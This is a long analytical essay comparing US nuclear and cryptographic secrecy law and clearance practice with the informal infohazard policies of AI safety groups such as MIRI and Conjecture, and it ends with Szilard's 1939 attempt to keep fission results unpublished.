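# State nuclear and cryptographic secrecy compared with infohazard norms in AI safety

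## State secrets and the infohazard norms of AI safety researchers

Governments keep some kinds of knowledge secret by law. The best-known example is the design of nuclear weapons, and another is cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In recent years a much smaller group, researchers who study how advanced artificial intelligence might go catastrophically wrong, has also begun to keep secrets, though no law requires it. They withhold some ideas because they think publishing them would help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. They call such ideas infohazards, short for "information hazards".

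The practice has critics, many of them inside the same circles. They see insularity in it: a group that decides for itself what outsiders may read always has an excuse for not showing its work. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, had an intern, Corey Wood, summarise the main writing on the subject. Wood's notes include a survey of effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety. A few of them complained that certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts thought necessary, and that this hurt the community. (The notes don't tie the complaint to AI in particular.)

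Defenders reply that serious scientists have done the same and nobody calls them a clique for it. Physicists held back papers on nuclear fission before the United States had a substantial bomb project, and some cryptographers later agreed to show their papers to an intelligence agency before publishing them. This history is familiar in the AI safety community. The *Information Hazards* page on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, lists a post on Cold War lessons among those about AI, along with an excerpt from United States v. Progressive, the 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work.

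### How a state keeps a secret

A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. In the United States, an authorized official judges how much damage disclosure would do to national security and marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret accordingly. The marking shows everyone who handles the document which rules apply, and an official can later remove it. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government produces, owns or controls, so it generally doesn't cover an alarming discovery that a chemist makes in a private laboratory without public money.

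Nuclear information is the exception, because United States atomic energy law treats a whole subject, roughly the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their nuclear material, as secret unless the government has declassified it. Information in this category is called Restricted Data. A new fact about bomb design is secret without an official having to judge it dangerous, because Congress made the category secret in advance. On the usual reading, the law applies even to a fact that a private person works out unaided, a doctrine called "born secret". The courts have never finally ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. Of all forms of state secrecy, it comes closest to what AI safety researchers attempt, since it covers ideas that private individuals come up with.

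A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may receive classified information. To judge whether an applicant will keep a secret, investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, and talk to people who know the applicant. Others judge whether the applicant is a good physicist or believes in the project.

Under the need-to-know rule, even a person with a security clearance sees only the secrets that their own task requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied the rule strictly. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran uranium-enrichment machinery without knowing what it was for. The rule limits how much any one spy or careless talker can give away, but it also limits how many people can see enough of the work to notice that something is wrong with it.

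An infohazard norm is much looser than state secrecy. It is an informal expectation, or an organisation's own policy, that people do not share infohazards freely. No statute backs it, and no investigator vets the people it covers. Some organisations have written rules, drafted by their own staff.

### Who withholds, and what

The AI safety research community is small. People in the field informally counted a few hundred researchers in 2022 and roughly a thousand in 2025. Some work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the oldest, and Redwood Research. Others work at universities, at small companies such as Conjecture in London, or on safety teams at the large AI developers. They argue with one another on a handful of websites, chiefly LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where research results appear alongside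 gossip and proposals for new norms.

AI safety researchers mostly withhold ideas, such as a possible way to make AI systems learn faster or reason better, or a finding about the inner workings of a trained network that would help an engineer build a stronger one. Much safety research could help in both areas, because understanding a system well enough to control it may also mean understanding it well enough to improve it. MIRI has kept its results "nondisclosed by default" since 2018, and Conjecture published an internal infohazard policy in 2022. Many researchers have no policy and decide case by case.

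LessWrong post titles give a fair idea of how unsettled the norms are. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, posted "Needed: AI infohazard policy". Two years later another member asked what the best current policy was. In October 2024 someone asked whether there was a way to find others who had hit on the same possible infohazard without revealing it publicly. A physicist with a clearance would take that question to a security officer, but a researcher with an infohazard has no such person to ask, so this one asked on a public forum.

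The advice that does exist is fairly sensible. Nonlinear's notes set out one procedure for deciding whether to keep information secret. A researcher first asks how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If it is not very potent, the researcher carries on as normal. If it is, the researcher asks how many other people already have it or soon will. If many do, silence achieves little, and it makes more sense to control what people do with the knowledge, for instance by outlawing the building of a weapon based on it. The researcher considers secrecy only if the information is both potent and rare. Wood's example is the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons when only the United States had it.

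The procedure is only as good as the guess about rarity. People in favour of withholding argue that a secret idea can be published later, but publication can't be undone. They add that many people who would misuse an idea couldn't have thought of it themselves. Against withholding, Wood lists lost progress, newcomers who never enter a field that looks empty, and the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something advertises it. Nobody knows how often suppression backfires in this way, because successful suppressions can't be counted.

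### What "infohazard" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. His definition, as reproduced on LessWrong, is a risk that comes from spreading "(true) information", or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information could do harm or help somebody else to do it. Bostrom used the term for the risk, while later writers mostly use it for the information itself, but the change makes little difference.

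The definition covers only true information, so a false idea about how to build powerful AI isn't an information hazard, even if it misleads people or wastes their time. A researcher who calls an unpublished idea an infohazard is therefore claiming both that it is dangerous and that it is correct, and outsiders can check neither claim while the idea stays unpublished.

Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information travels and by the harm it does. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard lies in a general thought that can do harm without the details. Nonlinear's notes mention the Tylenol poisonings as an example. Anyone could have put poison into a pharmacy's capsules for years, but several people did so once the news had spread the idea. An attention hazard arises when someone points to knowledge that is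 already public and so shows others which part of it is worth having. State secrecy is best suited to protecting data, while AI safety researchers worry mainly about ideas and attention, which are harder to control.

The harm that the researchers fear from publication fits better under Bostrom's "development hazard" than under his "artificial intelligence hazard". A development hazard is the harm that can follow when progress in a field gives people new capabilities. An artificial intelligence hazard is the threat from a program that is dangerous because of its cognitive sophistication, not because of any machinery it controls.

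Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks his own community misuses the word "infohazard". In a July 2022 post titled "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info", he argues that the word should refer to information that harms the person who learns it. Film spoilers fit this definition, and they have their own line in Bostrom's table. Someone who learns how to build a weapon isn't harmed by the knowledge and may be eager to have it, but other people may be harmed later. When the same word covers both kinds of information, a request to keep quiet for the world's sake can be mistaken for an effort to protect the listener.

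Some writers prefer the term "exfohazard" for the collectively destructive kind, meaning information that becomes dangerous when it gets out. Thane Ruthenis used the word in the titles of two LessWrong posts, in December 2022 and December 2023. The second urges people not to share what would be exfohazardous on *other people's* models of AI risk. This norm is demanding because it asks researchers to stay silent about information they themselves think is harmless. The new word has not displaced "infohazard", which in AI safety still usually means the collectively destructive kind. Only that kind bears on a comparison with state secrets, because governments classify bomb designs to prevent their misuse, not to spare readers distress.

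### Who draws the comparison

MIRI paid for research on the nuclear precedent, and in 2015 it published Katja Grace's 72-page study of Leó Szilárd, the Hungarian-born physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results from Germany. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, gives two reasons for the study: to check the familiar story that Szilárd foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced its risk, and to look for lessons for highly advanced AI. The findings were mixed, and MIRI deserves credit for commissioning the study and publishing results that did not fully support the precedent.

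Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has reportedly gone further and compared himself with Szilárd. The report comes from a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval carried in Russian and Digi24 summarised in Romanian in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*. Amodei also recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, to his staff. The comparison fits his June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), in which Emily Chang raised the parallel with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Amodei identified with Szilárd instead and called for checks and balances on AI development. His answer concerned responsibility more than secrecy, so MIRI's study is stronger evidence that people use the history to justify withholding information.

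In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, a talk to physicists, the historian Wellerstein proposed to draw lessons from nuclear secrecy for controlling information about other technologies that may threaten human survival. He discussed how to protect national security and still let research flourish, which physicists of the time called the "problem of secrecy".

The broader comparison between AI itself and nuclear weapons is now widespread. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that it has won out over at least fifty other analogies, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. It has also drawn heavy criticism. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. According to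 Minval, the *Foreign Affairs* essay objects that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that private companies build AI, whereas states built the bomb. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) acknowledges that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large AI model) but finds few other important similarities.

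These critics are mostly arguing about treaties and inspectors, so their objections don't necessarily refute the narrower comparison between state secrecy and infohazard norms. Even if AI is quite unlike a bomb, it might be right to withhold an idea about AI for the same reason it was right to withhold a measurement about uranium. Some of the objections do apply to secrecy, though. If the scarcity of uranium did much to stop the spread of bombs, then secrecy did less than the story suggests.

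### The shape of the argument

An argument from analogy starts from features that two cases share and infers that they share a further one. Laid out in steps, the defence of infohazard norms goes like this:

1. Certain physicists and cryptographers understood a powerful technology early, believed that it could do great harm, and had ideas that would have helped others to build or use it.
2. They were right to withhold those ideas.
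3. AI safety researchers are in the same position with respect to AI.
4. So AI safety researchers are probably right to withhold theirs.

The shared features support the inference only to the extent that they are what made the earlier secrecy right. If it was right for another reason, such as a war, a government that could enforce it or a stock of uranium that nobody else had, then the likeness in step 3 does not help. Step 2 is also open to dispute, and step 3 assumes that the researchers have dangerous ideas, which is part of what the critics doubt.

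A more modest version of the argument needs much less support. If a critic claims that secrecy *by itself* shows a group to be insular, one sensible physicist who kept a secret is enough to refute the claim. But the refutation establishes little, since alchemists and frauds have kept secrets too. Citing the physicists as the precedent assumes that AI safety researchers resemble them rather than the alchemists, which is the point in dispute.

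State secrecy and the infohazard norms of AI safety researchers differ in several ways that seem relevant to the comparison. Officials classify information under laws that a legislature passed and can repeal, while an AI safety group acts on its own judgement. A security clearance follows an investigation, while entry to a private research circle may depend on friendship, reputation or agreement with its views. AI safety researchers also often withhold ideas that someone could use without first finding scarce material, as the builder of a nuclear weapon would have to.

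The other three differences concern knowledge. Later verification was possible for the bomb because it exploded in front of witnesses, but it is far from clear what could verify an idea about AI that nobody ever publishes. Outside trust matters because most people must judge the secret-keepers without seeing the secret, and a weapons laboratory and a small nonprofit give them very different evidence to judge by. The last difference is internal scrutiny, meaning whether enough able people with reason to find mistakes can see the work. A secret project with thousands of scientists may include such people, while a group of ten may not.

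## Who decides, who is admitted and what happens to those who talk

Any system of secrecy has to settle which information is secret, who may have it, who hears complaints and what happens to a person who talks. United States law settles all of this in writing for nuclear weapons, though some of its rules are worse than they look. AI safety organisations have worked out their own answers informally, and critics underrate a few of them.

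### Nuclear secrets by statute

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The doctrine that such data is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, rests on the lack of any other exception, although the phrase does not appear in the Act.

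Taken literally, the definition covers much of the engineering in a civilian nuclear power station. The government had to release an enormous amount of information to make a nuclear industry possible, and the Act requires the Department of Energy to keep reviewing what else it can publish without undue risk. Officials write their decisions into classification guides, which list the facts on each topic that are secret and at what level. A trained classifier at a weapons laboratory can then compare a new document with the guide instead of guessing how dangerous it is. The guides for weapons topics are often secret too, so an outsider generally can't find out exactly what the law forbids.

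The penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on the person's intent. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who has reason to believe that the disclosure will have that effect faces up to ten years in prison. A government employee or contractor who, without such intent, knowingly tells an unauthorised person faces a fine of up to $12,500.

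The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. In March 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred The Progressive from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had never held a clearance and had worked from unclassified material and interviews, but the government's case rested partly on the born-secret doctrine. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case before an appeal court could rule, and the article came out that November.

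### Getting a clearance and losing one

An applicant for a clearance fills out a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. Officials then weigh the results against published guidelines and resolve doubts against the applicant. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear work, and the higher one, Q, makes its holder eligible for access to the most sensitive Restricted Data. The government has traditionally reinvestigated clearance holders about every five years, and it now also runs automated checks of their criminal and financial records in between.

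The department can also revoke a clearance. It normally suspends the holder's access and sends a letter explaining its concerns. The holder can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer, call witnesses, and appeal an unfavorable decision to a panel inside the department. Disputes rarely go further. The Supreme Court held in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988) that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and judges have since been reluctant to question clearance decisions.

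A hearing does not guarantee a fair result either. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Secretary of Energy voided the decision in 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death.

Vetting can also fail by passing someone whom officials would have examined more closely if they had known more. That is the worry about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power the supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons tests at laboratories such as Los Alamos. Unnamed sources told CNN that the Department of Energy gave Huang a Q clearance in 2019, according to an agency summary in the Free Press Journal (2026). A new investigation would have been due in 2024, and officials reviewed his status again in March 2026, when he joined the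 president's science council. Applicants must declare close or continuing contact with foreign nationals, and contacts with Chinese citizens get particular attention.

Jensen Huang testified that he met Alice Huang, an executive at a data-centre company in Singapore, in late 2023 and had a relationship with her from 2024 through 2025 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*). US officials believe that she was a spy for China. When two congressional committees asked about his clearance, he did not recall its level, whether he had received training for it, or whether he had told the government about his affairs. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from a Republican majority that was openly angry with him. Readers can check it against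 the full text, which the committee published three days later with page references in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Huang rejects his critics' conclusion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told lawmakers he did not think Alice Huang was a spy, did not believe he had ever given her sensitive information, and had never been warned about her by the government. He also said his lawyers had advised him that he did not have to declare her on the forms. President Trump has said that officials saw no national security risk in him. None of these reports shows that a nuclear secret reached anyone. CNN's sources, relayed by the Greek site Newsbomb in *CNN* (2026), said the clearance would have let him see nuclear secrets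 only when his duties required it, so the need-to-know rule may have limited the damage a lapse could do.

Huang's clearance is no longer active. One source told CNN that the government had recently revoked it, for reasons that remain unclear. If the 2024 investigation took place on schedule, it fell in the year the relationship began, and Huang reportedly still held a top-level clearance in March 2026. Officials either didn't know about the relationship or knew and didn't act on it. If they didn't know, that would show how heavily vetting depends on what applicants disclose. But there was a written rule about foreign contacts, and Congress could question Huang about it under oath. Outsiders have no such rule to cite or witness to call when a small research group trusts the wrong colleague.

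### Private inventors and private codes

The government's power over private ideas is much less complete outside nuclear weapons. The fullest account of how it used that power is *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations that covers inventions, cryptography and Restricted Data. The committee was scathing about the government's treatment of inventions.

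Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an inventor who applies for a patent may receive an order to keep the invention secret. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any private application whose disclosure might harm national security. If the head of an agency believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order secrecy. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. In 1980 an inventor who deliberately disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both, and could lose the patent application.

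The Act gave inventors an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and a right to compensation, but the committee found that regulations sent them first to the agency that had asked for the secrecy order. The Patent Office could not challenge that agency's opinion, and the military services had delegated the power to issue such opinions far down the ranks. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. A military patent board had asked for more than 41,000 orders over forty years, but witnesses could count only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, ten of which had been denied.

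The one-year limit had little effect for most of this period, because an order issued during a national emergency lasted until six months after the emergency ended. President Truman had declared one in December 1950, and it kept orders in force without review until March 1979. The committee's best example is a set of radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company, Conductron, made for the F-111 aircraft. The patent application went under a secrecy order in 1963, and the tiles themselves were classified. By 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap, and the Air Force expected to pay about $650,000 to burn it. Molten metal would have stuck to the furnace walls, making the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

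George Davida's case was shorter but alarmed academics more. Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. In April 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had him put under a secrecy order. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later called the order a "bureaucratic error" because the material had already been published. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no internal way to challenge it. Inman had a higher-level committee review such requests only after the press took up the case, and the committee found the order unwarranted.

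Under the new procedure, the reviewers disagreed about a device for scrambling radio conversations, designed by Carl Nicolai and three others, and Inman imposed a secrecy order himself. He explained that he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when there was uncertainty. That default may be reasonable, but it means an inventor can be placed under a secrecy order even after persuading half the experts.

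Inman also conceded that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in an academic journal. The government's power to classify private research came from patent and export laws, and a mathematician could avoid patent law by mailing his work to a journal instead of applying for a patent. Inman wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials had once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen. He did have influence over funding, because the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of such research, had begun sending its cryptography proposals to the NSA for review. In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, a theoretical computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called him to say that the NSA would like to pay for the work. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money in the climate of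 the time, and wondered what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused.

The House Committee on Government Operations thought the record left little doubt about the NSA's intentions. But the law did not give the agency what it wanted, so cryptographers and the NSA turned to voluntary prepublication review through the Public Cryptography Study Group. AI safety researchers are in much the same legal position as Adleman, because they have no patent application and no general statute forbids them to publish their ideas.

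### MIRI, Conjecture and EleutherAI

MIRI (2018) announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in a long blog post, mostly about research strategy, under the name of Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation. The rule, stated in one sentence, is that most results stay inside unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. The policy has only one category, and the post doesn't specify who decides, how to settle disagreements or any penalty for talking. The closest thing to a procedure is in a footnote on closed research retreats, whose ideas nobody would share except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. The policy can also be read more leniently, as allowing release without any process if everyone involved thinks the work obviously should go out.

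Soares gave several reasons for the rule, only some of which concern danger. He worried that some safety insights would also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones. He also thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas weren't much use to outsiders, that writing them up took time, and that researchers think more freely when they don't have to justify themselves to an audience. He reported that colleagues found their brainstorming went further in closed sessions.

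These are respectable reasons, but they mean that a result MIRI hasn't disclosed may be unfinished rather than an infohazard. A government official has to tie a secret to national security, however loosely, and can't classify a memo just because its author dislikes writing papers.

MIRI said openly that it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate, get useful criticism and persuade donors that the work deserved support. It spoke of "potentially very long delays" before release and set no date. It also acknowledged that the longer it waited, the less time others would have to build on a result and the more likely they were to rediscover it independently.

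Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) looks far more like a government's. It classifies every internal project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who know about it. Employees can share private information within a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research. They can share public information with anyone, but should still use some discretion. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It explicitly excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company.

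Conjecture's list of likely infohazards includes code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a published technique. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it is sensible to include it. The list has only five items, and Conjecture has nothing like a classification guide. One reader who had hoped for a way to tell which ideas are dangerous complained that Conjecture had written a process document.

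The project leader and an "appointed infohazard coordinator", at the time Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, choose the level of each new project. Anyone can ask for a project to start as a secret. The default is to agree, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To make it public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and it mentioned Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all prominent in the field, as candidates. Another reader noticed that the unanimity rule has the odd effect of making a secret harder to release as more people learn it.

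At Conjecture, a member who wants to let someone into a secret talks to the project leader and then tells the rest of the group, any of whom can object. The coordinator settles objections and can veto even a unanimous team. The company calls need to know its "default mantra" and defends it with a short calculation. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. With thirty people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. The same calculation shows why governments divide their secrets so finely. If a thousand people who are each 99.9 per cent reliable all know a secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is only about 37 per cent.

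Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, and if he is the suspect, a named deputy decides. The company could sue over a breach of the agreement, but nobody would go to prison for it. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", which it thought was enough because the field was so small.

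These rules draw partly on experience at EleutherAI, an open-source research collective that does much of its work in public chat channels. Some of its members went on to found Conjecture. EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything. Its members tried to weigh each publication, and they held back some discoveries. But an open community can contain only so much, because by the time anyone asks whether an idea in a public channel is dangerous, everyone in the channel has had the chance to read it. Conjecture's founders concluded that a good policy should make people share information deliberately, without making it as hard as possible to share. EleutherAI continued to work in the open, and Conjecture's policy treats a post in EleutherAI's public channels as publication.

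Anyone can look up whether the Atomic Energy Act is still law, but it is hard to tell whether either written policy is still in force. MIRI doesn't seem to have announced an end to its policy, but it has since moved most of its effort from technical research to public argument and policy work, so the policy applies to less of what it does. Conjecture's website has the July 2022 version of its policy, which calls for quarterly reviews, but no record of any review's outcome.

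Neither is quite the infohazard policy that Kosoy called for in 2020, though she commented on Conjecture's draft. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, which would make it easier for them to trust one another, but its rules still bind only its own staff and the people who agree to share its secrets. LessWrong members were still posting requests for advice in 2022 and 2024, which suggests that independent researchers had no standard to follow.

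### A researcher who disagrees

Suppose a researcher wants to publish an idea that a senior colleague thinks is dangerous, and the researcher disagrees.

A Los Alamos researcher who has an idea about warheads takes it to a classifier, who checks it against the classification guide. If the guide lists the topic as secret, her own view of the danger makes no difference while the classification stands. She can formally challenge it and appeal if the challenge is denied, but she has to stay silent in the meantime. If she publishes anyway, she will probably lose her clearance and her job, and she may be prosecuted. A prosecutor would have to prove what she knew or intended.

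A university researcher who has never held a clearance is in some ways worse off than a cleared scientist who has the same idea about nuclear weapons. On the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, her idea is classified from the moment she has it, but she can't read the classification guide that would tell her so. She could ask the Department of Energy, or publish and find out whether its lawyers object.

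In 1978, the Invention Secrecy Act did not apply to a researcher who sent a new cipher to a journal, but if she tried to patent it first, a middle manager at the NSA could have it suppressed.

Now suppose the idea is a faster way to train neural networks. At MIRI in 2018 she would have to persuade her colleagues, but the announced policy doesn't specify how many of them or what would count as a good enough argument. Conjecture's policy sets out the steps: she would propose a lower level of secrecy, persuade every member of the project and the coordinator, and then persuade most of a panel of outsiders. A single colleague could stop her, and she could not appeal. If she works alone, she can post the idea on a forum immediately. She would probably face nothing worse than angry comments and, if people thought she was reckless, fewer invitations.

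The arithmetic of leaks also applies to honest disagreement. If ten independent researchers hit on the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors have called this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the least worried person decides for everybody. Conjecture's unanimity rule solves this problem inside the company but creates the opposite one. If ten project members each have a veto and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a harmless idea dangerous, the idea stays secret about 65 per cent of the time. These figures are invented and people's errors are not really independent, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. A government avoids both problems by letting one office decide, but that office's mistakes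 then affect everyone.

### What informality saves and what it costs

There are many arguments for keeping infohazard norms informal. Critics tend to treat the informality as simply a defect, and the comparison with state secrecy seems at first to support them.

The main advantage of an informal norm is that its mistakes mostly affect the organisation that adopted it. If MIRI wrongly withholds a harmless result, it loses feedback and perhaps donors, but anyone else who finds the result is free to publish it. By contrast, the NSA mistakenly silenced Davida, who had never agreed to keep its secrets. Rules that an organisation writes for itself are also easier to drop when they stop making sense. Conjecture's staff can change theirs at the next quarterly meeting, whereas the secrecy order on Conductron's tiles stayed in force for more than four years after the tiles stopped being secret.

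State procedures also look weaker on closer inspection. Inventors had a right to appeal and a right to compensation, but no court had ever conducted a review and hardly anyone had used the right to compensation. State secrets can also lack a release date, as in AI safety. Ordinary classified documents usually carry a date or event for declassification, but Restricted Data has no expiry date, and some of it has stayed secret since the 1940s. A defender of MIRI could fairly say that it was open about something governments do without much apology.

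Nobody has to work at MIRI or Conjecture, and an employee who disagrees can leave, but leaving can harm their career. The ideas stay behind, so someone who spends three years on secret projects has little to show the next employer, and a nondisclosure agreement can outlast the job. The field is also so small that the same few people may review papers, advise funders and sit on the panel that approves releases. A ruined reputation can therefore end a career in AI safety without a charge, a hearing or any proof of intent, whereas a physicist who loses a clearance at least gets a letter giving the reasons.

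The lack of a written standard is harder to excuse, because it would be so easy to fix. A public list of worked cases, with reasons, could help a researcher decide whether an idea is too dangerous to share, even if every case were old or invented. Without such a list, two careful people can reach opposite conclusions, and neither can show the other where the mistake lies. The lack of an appeal matters for a similar reason. Inman's agency corrected the Davida order only when someone other than the managers who had made it reviewed it.

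State secrecy also leaves written records. The House Committee on Government Operations could count the secrecy orders, trace the tiles through the files, obtain the letters between the NSA and the science foundation, and call officials to explain themselves. It published the results under an accusatory title. Nobody could write such a report about infohazards. MIRI did not promise to publish even a count of what it withheld. Conjecture keeps its access lists in folders that only project members can open and tells staff to pass on secrets by word of mouth where they can.

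## When physicists and cryptographers kept secrets voluntarily

A defender of infohazard norms could object that this report unfairly compares government secrecy at its most formal with private secrecy at its least formal. Nuclear physics and cryptography both had a voluntary phase. Physicists were keeping fission research out of print by 1940, before any atomic energy law existed, and some cryptographers later showed the NSA their papers although nothing obliged them to. If private scientists could hold back dangerous knowledge by agreement, the lack of a statute is a weak objection to AI safety researchers' norms.

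The voluntary schemes are much closer to MIRI's and Conjecture's policies than the Atomic Energy Act is, so it matters how they worked and why one of them collapsed.

### Szilard's pact and Joliot's refusal

In 1935, nearly four years before anyone discovered fission, Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and his patent applications made them suspect that he was after money. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from letters and interviews.

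In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split, or fission, released more neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, and perhaps someone could build a bomb. He sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that the subject ought to be secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explains that he thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions.

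On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could look for the neutrons. He explained that he might later send a cable asking for silence, and that he was writing so Joliot would understand it. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

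The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to stop their publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and had the journal hold the papers. When the three learned of the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons that each fission releases.

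A chain reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The Columbia group estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, so half of them would have to cause further fissions. This looked barely possible because other atoms absorbed so many neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40 per cent.

Szilard also thought Columbia could bring Joliot round by staying silent. If Paris kept publishing, Columbia would know Joliot's results but he would know none of Columbia's, so he would eventually have to join. Fermi wasn't persuaded, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took weeks to make it.

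Meanwhile, Szilard's friends recruited anyone they could. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, cabled him a full proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide it from military experts, but he agreed to go along. So did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States.

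Joliot said no. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would stick to an unprecedented pact, especially one that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, Joliot's group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also couldn't see how papers that passed between laboratories in four countries would stay out of German hands.

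In February, an American news service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. In March, it wrongly presented the French discovery as confirmation of that work, although the Carnegie neutrons were a harmless side effect that appeared seconds after fission. Around 5 April, the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the difference between the two findings, and Joliot replied that he would publish.

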